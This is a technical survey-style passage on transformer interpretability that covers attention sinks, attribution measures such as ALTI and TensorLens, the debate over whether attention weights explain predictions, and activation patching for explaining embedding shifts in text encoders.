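ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, can solve the same task without a sink, which supports the view that softmax causes sinks. But the task is artificial, and the models, like decoders, cannot attend to later tokens. The proof shows that sinks are necessary for one kind of on-off behaviour, but some sinks in a trained encoder may serve other purposes.

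Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that deep decoders use sinks to keep tokens from mixing too much. They changed single words in prompts to the decoder Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how the change spread through the hidden states. It spread much further when they removed the start-of-text token that serves as the sink.

They also derived an upper limit on how strongly one token's input can affect another's final hidden state. The limit sums over all paths between the two tokens through the layers, weighting each path by the product of the attention weights along it. If a sink takes 80% of the attention and the other weights shrink to a fifth of their size, a path that passes between tokens three times contributes 1/125 as much. The insertion formula shows the same effect in one layer. A sink with $e^{\text{score}}$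 = 40 would raise Z from 10 to 50 and lower the weight of the eight strong copies from 0.80 to 0.44.

Removing the start token also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input, which could itself make the model less stable. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, so it covers changes that pass through the value vectors but not changes in the attention weights.

In a decoder, editing a later word doesn't change the first token's key and value vectors. In an encoder, the classification and separator tokens can attend to the edited word, so their value vectors can change. When many positions give one of these tokens a weight of 0.8, even a small change in its value vector affects all of them. An encoder's sinks may therefore limit the spread of an edit less reliably than a decoder's, although no experiment described here tests this.

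In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) study how a model builds a sink, not what the sink is for. They traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2, a decoder, to a combination of three parts: a constant that each head adds to its queries, the first feed-forward block's response to the position vector of position 1, and the matrix that produces the keys. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of the text gave the first position an average attention weight of 0.56. Setting the query constant to zero lowered this to 0.25, and replacing the first token's position vector with the second token's lowered it to 0.02. Erasing the first token's embedding had no effect, so the sink depends on the token's position, not on the word.

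Other models lack one or another of these parts and still have sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism produces all sinks. BERT has query constants and learned position vectors, but the position of its closing separator varies with text length, so a circuit tied to one position could not explain the sink at that token.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, argue that attention sinks are fixed reference points by which the model can orient its other vectors, not an architectural artefact. Many decoders use the first token as this reference point, and some spread the role over several tokens. The encoders BERT and XLM-RoBERTa use both ends of the text, with attention shifting from the start token in early layers to the end token in deeper ones.

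Ruscio and colleagues describe encoders usefully, but their explanation for models with rotary position embeddings is less convincing. They argue that the first token has an advantage because the model doesn't rotate that token's vectors. But shifting all positions by the same amount leaves rotary scores unchanged, so the missing rotation can't favour the first token.

Some of these accounts are compatible, since a sink could limit mixing by switching heads off, and could arise from different circuits in different models. They disagree mainly over whether heads read anything from sinks. A sink that only switches heads off should have a value vector close to zero, but the vector could well matter if the sink supplies a shared reference.

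Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in vision transformers, which have no causal mask either. In DINOv2-G, a large model, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. Many deeper sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and their heads added nearly the same vector to every position, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting.

Setting a short value vector to zero barely changed the final hidden states of the patches, while replacing it with an ordinary value vector changed them much more. For broadcasting sinks, setting the value vector to zero had a large effect. Replacing it with the corresponding vector from another image had a much smaller effect, so these sinks seem to broadcast mostly the same content for every image.

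If text encoders have broadcasting sinks, a change in the broadcast vector would move all positions in the same direction, so it would not cancel under average pooling. The attention map alone doesn't show whether a sink is broadcasting or harmless, so it is worth measuring the length of each sink's value vector in both runs and how much the vector changes between them.

### Measures that include the values and the rest of the layer

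The measure that Kobayashi and colleagues used on BERT's special tokens is known as norm-weighted attention. For position i reading from position j, it is

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|,\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $b^V$ is a learned constant and $W^O$ is the head's slice of the output matrix. The length of f(x) varies a good deal. In one second-layer head of BERT it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

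Rarer tokens also tended to have longer f(x) vectors. The rank correlation between a token's frequency rank and the average length of f(x) was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. Replacing a common word with a rare one could therefore change what heads read from that position even if their attention stays the same, which is another reason to match control words by frequency.

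A comparison of two runs should use the length of the difference between the weighted vectors, because the difference between their lengths can miss a change in direction. If a weighted vector changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2), it moves by 2.83 but its length stays at 2, so subtracting two maps of norm-weighted attention would show no change for that vector.

Norm-weighted attention also leaves out everything in the layer except the attention heads. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, included the residual connection and layer normalization in a method called ALTI. If one treats the standard deviation that layer normalization divides by as a fixed number, the attention block's result $y_i$ is a sum of one vector $T_i(x_j)$ for each input position, plus a constant. ALTI scores each vector by how close it is to the result:

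$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\!\big(0,\;\|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\!\big(0,\;\|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the components. Squaring the components, as ordinary length does, would give outlier dimensions more influence.

For example, the vectors (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) add up to (3, 1). The sum has a length of 4 by this measure, and the two vectors are at distances of 1 and 3 from it. Subtracting each distance from the length gives scores of 3 and 1, so the vectors' shares are 75% and 25%. Multiplying the matrices of shares from successive layers estimates how much each input token contributes to each final hidden state.

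ALTI did well in tests on classifiers. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the tokens ALTI ranked highest from film-review sentences, the probability BERT gave to its original prediction fell by 0.317 on average, compared with 0.223 for the best gradient-based method and 0.074 for attention rollout, which averages the heads' attention maps and multiplies them across layers. For RoBERTa, the drop was 0.269 with ALTI and 0.231 with the best gradient-based method.

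But ALTI can miss a token that pulls a hidden state away from its previous direction. Suppose the result (3, 1) is instead the sum of (4, 1) and (−1, 0). The distance from (−1, 0) to the result is 5, which is more than the result's length of 4, so ALTI gives (−1, 0) a share of zero even though it moved the result by 1. Such opposing vectors may be the ones that matter when explaining a shift.

ALTI also omits the feed-forward block. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, include all the parts of the network. They run the model on a text and then fix three things at the values from that run: the attention weights, the standard deviations in layer normalization and, inside the feed-forward blocks, the ratio of each neuron's output to its input. With these fixed, every step is linear apart from learned constants, so the whole encoder reduces to

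$$h_i^{(L)}=\sum_j T_{ij}\,x_j+b_i .$$

Here $x_j$ is the input embedding at position $j$, and $T_{ij}$ is a matrix that maps $x_j$ to its contribution to the final hidden state at position $i$. For twelve tokens and 768 dimensions, these matrices contain about 85 million numbers in total, so in practice one computes only the part for the output of interest.

| Measure | Value vectors | Residual path | Layer normalization | Feed-forward blocks |
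|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | No | No | No | No |
| Norm-weighted attention | Yes | No | No | No |
| ALTI | Yes | Yes | After attention only | No |
| TensorLens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Atad and colleagues tested TensorLens by masking up to 30% of the tokens in film reviews, starting with those it rated most important. They measured the mean squared change in one final hidden state (the classification token's, for BERT and RoBERTa) and summarized the results as the area under a curve, where a larger area means the method found tokens with more effect. For BERT, TensorLens scored 0.158, while every method that combines attention maps scored less than 0.09. TensorLens also did better than the alternatives for RoBERTa at every share of masked tokens. For ModernBERT, it scored 0.112, compared with 0.077 for the best alternative. A simpler version that uses only the size of each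 matrix $T_{ij}$ scored 0.081, which suggests that much of the advantage depends on how the matrices are turned into a ranking.

The results were weaker for decoders. On Phi-1.5, TensorLens scored 0.892, while simply averaging a measure of values, residual path and normalization over the layers scored 0.934.

These tests show that TensorLens can find influential tokens, which is different from explaining a particular change. Atad and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error from using one text's fixed map to predict the result for a slightly changed text. The bound is the size of the map times the size of the input change, plus the distance between the two actual results. That distance is the shift one wants to explain. Predicting no shift would give an error of exactly that distance, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the fixed map does any better.

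It is more informative to compute the map for both runs and apply the three-term split to the whole encoder. With T and X for the clean map and input embeddings, and T′ and X′ for the perturbed ones,

$$T'X'-TX=T(X'-X)+(T'-T)X+(T'-T)(X'-X),$$

apart from the difference between the constants $b_i$. When "next" replaces "last", X′ − X is zero except at position 9. The term T(X′ − X) is then the shift that the new word would cause if the network processed it exactly as it processed the old one. The terms containing T′ − T come from changes in attention, normalization and feed-forward activity. If they dominate, an explanation based on the clean run's attention maps will miss most of the shift.

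### Routes outside the attention heads

The residual path carries the edited word's own change through the network without using attention. In T5, the difference between the two input embeddings at position 9 therefore remains part of the last layer's sum, before the final normalization. The residual path's contribution may be substantial in BERT as well. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier studies in which BERT's attention had little influence compared with the residual path.

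The feed-forward blocks can enlarge a difference or remove it. In the original design, a neuron outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Changing the input from −0.2 to 0.3 raises the output from 0 to 0.3, but an equal change from −2.0 to −1.5 leaves the output at 0. Two edits that move a hidden state equally far can therefore have very different effects after the block.

Feed-forward blocks can also change attention in later layers. When Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the first feed-forward block's position signals between the first two tokens in GPT-2, the average attention to the first position fell from 0.56 to 0.04. Swapping the raw position vectors at the same point left it at 0.56. So a head in layer 5 may change its attention because of a feed-forward block in layer 1, and the change would still appear as attention in that head's three-term split.

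Pooling is the last route, and it needs no interaction between tokens at all. If an edit adds 8 tokens to a text of 20, the new tokens make up 8/28, or 29%, of an average over all positions. Let e be the clean average before any projection and m the average final hidden state of the added tokens. If the original tokens' hidden states stay the same, the average moves by

$$\tfrac{8}{28}\,(m-e).$$

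This has the same form as the insertion formula, because averaging works like a head that gives every position the same weight. Here the vectors are final hidden states, and their lengths matter. If m is three times as long as e, the added tokens contribute a vector of length 0.86‖e‖ and the original ones a vector of length 0.71‖e‖. The added tokens then affect the embedding's direction more, although they make up less than a third of the positions.

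Averaging the perturbed run's hidden states over only the 20 original positions separates this direct effect from the rest. The distance between that average and e measures how far the original tokens' average hidden state moved. If the distance is small, most of the shift came from adding eight vectors to the average, and the original tokens' attention maps can explain little of it. The added tokens' hidden states may still depend on attention, since they also contain information from the rest of the sentence.

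## Whether attention weights can serve as the explanation

An explanation of a model's output is plausible if it makes sense to a human reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model computed the output. Suppose a head gives "next" more weight in the perturbed run than it gave "last" in the clean run. The shift in the embedding may come mostly from changed value vectors elsewhere, such as at the full stop, but most readers will still find the higher weight a plausible explanation because "next" is the new word.

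*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a way to test whether an explanation is faithful. Removing the components that the explanation marks as important should worsen the model's performance in proportion. In early experiments that the paper reviews, the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important for the task.

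Faithfulness is easily confused with plausibility. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) first describe a faithful measure as one that represents the model's true reasoning. They then define faithful attention as attention that falls mostly on words a human would judge relevant, which is closer to plausibility. If a classifier relied on a spurious cue, an attention map that correctly showed this would not count as faithful under the second definition.

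### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) make the main case against attention as an explanation in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mostly studied recurrent networks, not transformers. In their recurrent models, a bidirectional LSTM processes the words of a text forward and backward and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state one weight, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted sum.

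They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input, and the change in the prediction when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.3 between attention and leaving words out. Both values were about 0.1 on the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. The other two measures generally agreed much better with each other.

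These gradients are computed with the attention weights held fixed, so they miss any effect a word has by changing the weights. Leaving a word out captures that effect and gave similar results, so holding the weights fixed probably doesn't explain the weak agreement.

In a second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights of a trained model and changed nothing else. For one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to "waste" and predicted 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. The prediction was still 0.01 with different weights that emphasized "was", and randomly shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006.

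For each text, they also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones, as measured by JS divergence, while changing the classifier's prediction by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the divergence came close to its maximum of 0.69. The clearest exception was a model that recognized diabetes from hospital notes. When a patient had diabetes, changing the weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

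### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*, 2019) found the correlation results convincing but rejected the conclusion drawn from the replaced weights. Other weights might have produced the same prediction, but the model still used its learned weights to produce it. The alternative weights therefore don't show that the learned ones are unfaithful.

They also argued that the search had too much freedom. An average IMDB review in the dataset has 179 tokens, but the prediction is a single number. The weights must sum to 1 and leave that number unchanged, but these two constraints still let them vary in 177 independent directions. The search also treated each text separately and never checked whether the attention layer could produce the weights it found.

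Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending differently. They succeeded, but the attention differed less from the original than it had in the text-by-text search. To test whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals, they used each set to weight the words in a simple network that processes each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

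| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST film reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights did far worse than the original weights on three datasets but just as well on Anemia, so at least one of the four tasks seems to allow a different, equally useful set of weights.

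Tutek and Šnajder doubt that training an alternative model is a fair test. The new model has to copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, which may push it toward similar attention. This could partly explain why very different weights are hard to find by training.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention. On one news dataset, the LSTM scored 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal weights. The model barely benefits from learned weights there, so replacing them can't show much about attention as an explanation. On the diabetes data, the scores were 0.775 with learned weights and 0.706 with equal weights.

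### What the debate implies for two runs

Neither paper compares the attention maps for two versions of a text, so their results apply only partly here. Jain and Wallace show that attention weights can change almost completely while the model's prediction stays nearly the same. A large difference between two attention maps is therefore weak evidence that the change in attention caused the embedding to shift.

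An embedding has hundreds of components, so attention weights can change in fewer ways without altering it than without altering a single probability. New weights that keep a prediction at 0.01 may still change the vector from which the model computed it. For a head with 64-component value vectors and 179 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 114 independent directions while the head's whole output stays fixed, compared with 177 when only one number must stay fixed.

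The objection that the alternative weights are artificial does not apply to two runs, because the encoder computed both maps. The baseline in Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is still relevant. They trained eight models that differed only in their random seed and measured how much attention varied. On diabetes notes without the diagnosis, attention varied so much that the divergences from the text-by-text search looked less remarkable. Control edits provide this kind of baseline when comparing two runs.

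### Why the output does not fix the weights

The experiments with replaced weights looked for nearly identical predictions. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that different weights in a transformer can give exactly the same head output. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

If three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3, the attention weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give an output of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the weights (0, 1, 0) also give 2. The total variation distance between the two sets of weights is 1, the largest possible, but the rest of the network receives the same number from both. The two sets differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1). Adding a multiple of this vector changes neither the sum of the weights, since 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, nor the output, since 1 − 4 + 3 = 0.

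We can make the general argument by counting equations in the same way. Let δ be a change in one row of n attention weights, and let V be the matrix of value vectors, each with $d_v$ components.

1. The output stays the same if $\delta V=0$. This is one equation for each component, so $d_v$ equations.
2. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of δ must sum to 0. This adds one equation.
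3. With n unknowns and $d_v+1$ equations, at least $n-d_v-1$ independent directions of change remain.

For 128 tokens and value vectors with 64 components, that is at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 directions.

The weights also can't be negative. This limits how far they can move, but it doesn't remove any of the directions. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any direction keeps them positive. With a for the original row, the largest allowed multiple of δ is

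$$\lambda_{\max}=\min_{i:\,\delta_i<0}\frac{a_i}{|\delta_i|},$$

at which point the first weight reaches zero.

Some rows of attention weights can change much more than others without changing the output. In the three-position example, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) can move by a total variation distance of at most 0.02, but (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) can move to (0.5, 0, 0.5), a distance of 0.98. Both rows are equally concentrated, but the second can move further because a mixture of 1 and 3 can replace its main value, 2, while no mixture of 2 and 3 can replace the first row's main value, 1.

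In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that the head must also be able to produce the alternative weights. The attention scores come from queries and keys with 64 components, so at most 64 rows of the score matrix can be independent, however long the text is. They trained a one-layer encoder on IMDB reviews, sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and constructed 1,000 alternative maps for each, none of which the head could have produced.

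This is a fair criticism of the proof, but the test is weak. The head can produce only a tiny fraction of all alternative maps, so constructing maps at random would almost certainly miss the ones it can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues still think attention weights tend not to be unique.

The dispute matters less when comparing two runs. The program can record the attention weights, so the analyst doesn't have to infer them from the output. Non-identifiability means only that some of the measured divergence may have no effect on the head's output, and the attention term (A′ − A)V automatically leaves out that part. The twelve-token example sentence usually has no such part, because twelve value vectors with 64 components are normally linearly independent.

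A change in attention that has no effect with the clean values can still matter when the values also change. Suppose the weights move from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0, 1, 0) while the third value rises from 3 to 5. The output stays at 2, but with the old weights it would have risen to 3. The attention term is 0, the value term is 1 and the joint term is −1. The new weights prevented a shift, and an analyst who looked only at the attention term would miss this.

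### Attempts to make attention weights identifiable

Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which removes from each row of attention weights the component that has no effect on the output. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, both (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) become (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). In BERT, this removed the peaks in attention to the separator token in the middle layers and to punctuation in the last layers.

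Effective attention has several drawbacks for comparing two runs. Its rows need not sum to 1 (here the sum is 0.86), and some weights can be negative, so measures such as JS divergence no longer apply. If a text has no more tokens than the value vectors have components, effective attention is normally identical to raw attention, so it gives full weight even to a sink with a tiny value vector. Effective attention also depends on the value vectors, so a comparison can show a change in attention when only the values changed. For example, if both runs have the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) but the third value is 5 in the perturbed run, effective attention changes from (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) to (0.10, 0.20, 0.50).

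Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, try to fix the first drawback with "efficient attention". They remove only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights. The rows then sum to 1, and both sets of weights in the example become (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). The resulting weights can be negative, although the paper claims to prove that they can't. With the same values, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). The proof fails because it drops one weight and treats the rest as if they still summed to 1.

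Their experiments use older designs with one attention layer, not transformers. Replacing raw attention with efficient attention hardly changed the predictions, as the algebra guarantees. They also expect different weights that give the same prediction to have the same efficient attention. That follows only if the attention layer's whole output is also the same, which a matching prediction doesn't ensure.

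Another approach is to change the encoder. Bhardwaj and colleagues enlarged the value vectors from 64 to 512 components and added the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. In principle, this makes attention identifiable for texts of up to 512 tokens. In the trained model, attention was identifiable only up to about 380 tokens, because some value vectors were combinations of others. With 64-component keys, accuracy on IMDB was 0.877, compared with 0.803 for the usual design. With very small keys, the two designs did about equally well.

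*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) proposes a language model that keeps attention output separate from feed-forward output to clarify attention's causal role. Such designs may be useful for new models, but they can't explain a shift in an existing encoder. Even when a head's attention weights are unique, they show only how the head combined its value vectors, not whether the result affected the embedding.

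### Why weight on a position is not weight on a word

These fixes all apply to a single attention layer. In a deep encoder, the hidden state at the position of "party" soon contains information from the rest of the sentence. A head in layer 9 that attends to this position may be using information about "party", about "next" or about both.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT on sentence pairs with an average length of 58 tokens. They computed how strongly each hidden state responds to a small change in each input embedding, then divided each response by the total for that hidden state to get the token's share. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own in 30% of cases.

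Even so, the tokens remained recognizable. After a learned linear transformation, the nearest input token was the correct one for 93% of last-layer hidden states. It is therefore reasonable to label a position in a deep layer with its word, although the hidden state there also contains other information that a head can use. The shares also describe very small changes to the input, and the effect of swapping whole words may spread differently.

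Mixing may also explain much of the weak agreement Jain and Wallace found. An LSTM's hidden states can contain information from any word in the text. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

Tutek and Šnajder tried to keep each LSTM hidden state close to its own word. One method penalized the distance between the hidden state and the word's input embedding, and another also trained the model to restore masked words. They conclude that such methods make attention more credible as an explanation of recurrent models. The masking task is unlikely to be enough for transformers, since BERT's training already includes it and BERT's hidden states still mix in a lot of information from other tokens.

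### What attention rollout assumes

Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back through the layers to the input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's attention maps over the heads and mix the result with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection. They then multiply the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=0.5\,A^{(\ell)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}.$$

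The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of input token j reaches position i.

For example, suppose "week" gives 0.8 of its attention to "last" and 0.2 to itself in layer 1, and attends only to itself in layer 2. The second map shows no attention from "week" to "last". But with the residual connection, the hidden state at "week" is 40% "last" and 60% "week" after layer 1, and layer 2 keeps this mixture, so rollout gives "last" a share of 40%.

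Attention rollout assumes that hidden states mix in proportion to the attention weights, and that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. It leaves out the value vectors, the differences between heads, layer normalization and the feed-forward blocks. (Mondal and Jagtap write that it also ignores the residual connection, but rollout includes the identity matrix to represent it.) *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for influence under this approximation, not for the exact evolution of the hidden states.

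Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the prediction. The rank correlation between these effects and the last layer's attention was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. But raw attention in the first layer, where the hidden states have not yet mixed, reached 0.69, so it gave most of the improvement without tracing attention through the layers. They also compared last-layer attention with gradients in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film-review sentences. The correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

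The difference between two runs' rollout matrices shows how the attention paths changed under these assumptions, but it does not capture any changes that pass through the value vectors. If "next" received the same attention as "last" in every layer, the two matrices would be identical even though the embedding had changed.

More recent evidence from text encoders, such as the 2026 masking tests by Atad and colleagues, also supports methods that use more than the attention weights.

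### Which statements about attention divergence hold up

An analyst can safely report that, at "week", a head moved 0.3 of its attention from position 8 to position 9. The encoder computed both sets of weights, so the report is correct even if other weights were possible. In the first layer, the analyst can also name the words at those positions. In later layers, less attention to position 8 doesn't necessarily mean that the head takes less information from "party", the word at that position.

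A small divergence limits the size of the attention term, but a large one does not show that the term is large, since the term can be zero even when all the attention moved.

No divergence measure can establish that the embedding moved because a head's attention changed. A large attention term makes this explanation more credible, but testing it requires an intervention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) intervenes on decoders by redirecting 16% to 24% of the attention and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. The corresponding experiment in an encoder would use the attention weights from the clean run in the perturbed run and measure how far the embedding moves back.

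## Testing causes by copying activations between runs

Comparing two runs yields suspects, such as a head whose attention changed a lot or a layer where the hidden states move apart. Activation patching tests a suspect by copying its value from one run into the other and checking whether the embedding moves. For an encoder, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean input. Store its embedding e and the internal quantities of interest, such as hidden states, head outputs, attention weights or value vectors.
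2. Run the model on the perturbed input and store the embedding e′.
3. Run it on the perturbed input again, but overwrite one quantity with its stored clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual and returns a patched embedding e″.
4. Measure how much closer e″ is to e than e′ was.

Recovery is the share of the perturbation's effect that the patch undoes. With cosine similarity to the clean embedding as the measure, it is

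$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\cos(e'',e)-\cos(e',e)}{1-\cos(e',e)},$$

because the clean embedding's similarity to itself is 1. Suppose the perturbed embedding has a similarity of 0.70 to the clean one, and restoring one head's output raises this to 0.85. The recovery is then 0.15/0.30, or 50%. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalize in the same way for decoders, with the difference between two candidate answers' scores in place of the similarity.

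A recovery of 50% doesn't mean that the head carried half of the shift. For embeddings of length 1, one minus the cosine is half the squared distance, so the distance to the clean embedding fell only from 0.77 to 0.55, or by 29%. Conversely, a patch that halves the distance has a recovery of about 75%, so two heads that each supply half of the shift would both score about 75%. To get shares that add up, one can measure how far the patch moves the embedding along the line back to the clean one:

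$$\frac{(e''-e')\cdot(e-e')}{\|e-e'\|^2}.$$

This gives each of the two heads 50%, provided that e is the embedding before the model scales it to length 1.

### A ceiling and a floor

Two controls make a recovery easier to interpret. The first is a full patch, which restores everything and shows the maximum possible recovery. In an encoder this should be 100%, and anything less indicates a mistake in the procedure, such as active dropout or mismatched positions.

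The second control is a random patch, which overwrites the same quantity with a value unrelated to the clean text. It gives a floor for recovery, since a patch can raise the similarity just by damaging the representation. Suppose unrelated texts have an average similarity of 0.75 to the clean embedding, as can happen in a strongly anisotropic model. If the perturbed embedding is at 0.70, a patch that wipes out the sentence's content could move it to 0.75, which counts as a recovery of 17%.

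A stored value from an unrelated sentence is a better random patch than a vector of noise because the model can produce it. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a study of a decoder, uses similar controls. One tests whether any different state would have the same effect, and another tests whether any state from a correct answer would.

### Patching in both directions

The procedure above copies clean values into the perturbed run, which tests whether a clean value is sufficient to bring the embedding back. Copying perturbed values into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary to keep the embedding where it was. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions are not mirror images. They illustrate this with two components that feed a third, and the same logic applies to two heads that affect an embedding:

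| Patch | Either head alone keeps the embedding clean | The embedding needs both heads |
|---|---|---|
| One clean output into the perturbed run | The embedding recovers | Nothing happens |
| One perturbed output into the clean run | Nothing happens | The embedding shifts |

An analyst who patches in only one direction can therefore miss both heads. Since nobody knows beforehand how the heads interact, it makes sense to patch in both directions.

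### Patches that succeed by construction

In an encoder, everything after a layer depends only on the hidden states that the layer returns. Replacing all twelve hidden states after layer 3 with their clean values therefore makes the rest of the computation identical to the clean run, and the recovery is 100%. The same is true at every other layer, so patching whole layers produces a flat line at 100%, regardless of the edit or how the model processed it.

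(A decoder that writes an answer is different. Every new token also reads the prompt's keys and values in the layers before the patch, and these are still perturbed. So a whole-layer patch can recover less than 100% there, and the recovery can vary with depth.)

Some single-position patches have equally predictable results. When "next" replaces "last", the inputs differ only at position 9, so restoring the input embedding there fully restores the original output. If the output embedding is the first position's final hidden state, restoring that position after the last layer also recovers 100%, and patching the other positions at that point has no effect.

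The informative patches restore only part of the computation:

- **Some positions.** One can restore "week" alone after layer 6, or every position except 9. In a decoder there is no point in patching positions before the edited word, as *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) notes, but in an encoder any position may carry part of the shift.
- **One head's output.** The patch can cover all positions or only some.
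- **Attention weights alone.** The head then combines the perturbed run's value vectors using the clean weights.
- **Value vectors alone.** The head then combines clean value vectors using the perturbed weights.

Restoring the weights and restoring the values have overlapping effects, because each also removes the joint term of the three-term split. These patches can also mislead when changes in weights and values cancel. In the earlier example of a head with two positions, the output was 1 in the clean run and 0.9 in the perturbed run. Restoring only the weights gives 0.5, and restoring only the values gives 1.8. Each patch moves the output further from its clean value, although restoring both would bring it back exactly. A negative recovery can therefore mean that a patch has removed one of two changes that were offsetting each other.

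### An inserted token without a clean counterpart

An inserted token has no corresponding state to copy from the clean run. The simplest solution is to add a token to the clean input at the same position. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) investigated why a search encoder scores a document higher when someone appends a query word, such as "snowfall". They appended the filler word "a" to the comparison document, so both inputs had the same length and every position had a counterpart. Like other matched controls, this comparison leaves out the part of the shift that both words cause.

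To study the whole shift, one can compare with the unedited text and patch only the original tokens. With average pooling, these patches cannot reverse 100% of the shift, because the inserted token still counts in the average. It is best to first measure the most they can reverse, by restoring all the original tokens after the last layer, and to judge the other patches against that maximum.

Setting the inserted token's attention scores to minus infinity stops the heads from attending to it. Its weight becomes zero, and the softmax rescales the other weights. Doing this in every head and excluding the token from pooling restores the clean embedding, as long as the original tokens keep their old position numbers or distances. Blocking the token in one head at a time then shows which heads matter. A narrower patch keeps the inserted token's weight α and sets each original token's weight to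 1 − α times its clean value. This restores only how the head divided its attention among the original tokens.

### What patching has found in encoders

Most patching studies use decoders, but some use the encoders in search engines. *MechIR* (2025) provides software for patching these encoders by layer, position and head. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff patched TAS-B, a model that has six layers with 12 heads each and takes its embedding from the classification token. They used the 100 queries for which appending a word changed document scores most, and measured how much patching restored the score rather than the similarity to a clean embedding.

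When they patched hidden states one position at a time, the effect was at first at the appended word and at earlier occurrences of the same word. In the last two layers it moved to the classification token. They also patched individual heads and found four, all in the first four layers, that recovered the whole difference in score and more. (A score can overshoot like this. Similarity to the clean embedding can't exceed 1, so an overshoot would appear there as a lower recovery.)

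Two of the four heads mainly attended from the appended word to its other occurrences. The other two didn't, but patching them still had a strong effect, so a search for attention between repeated words would have missed them. The four heads had almost no effect on the least relevant documents, and no head stood out when the researchers instead replaced a query word with a filler.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) tests a change closer to the single-word swap in the party sentence. It compares documents that differ in one gendered word at the same position, using five encoders. Three take their embedding from the classification token, and two average the token vectors. In the classification-token model described in detail, the patching effect at the gendered word faded in later layers while the effect at the classification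 token grew. In the averaging model, the effect stayed at the gendered word and remained roughly as strong. Both results are what we would expect from how each model forms its embedding.

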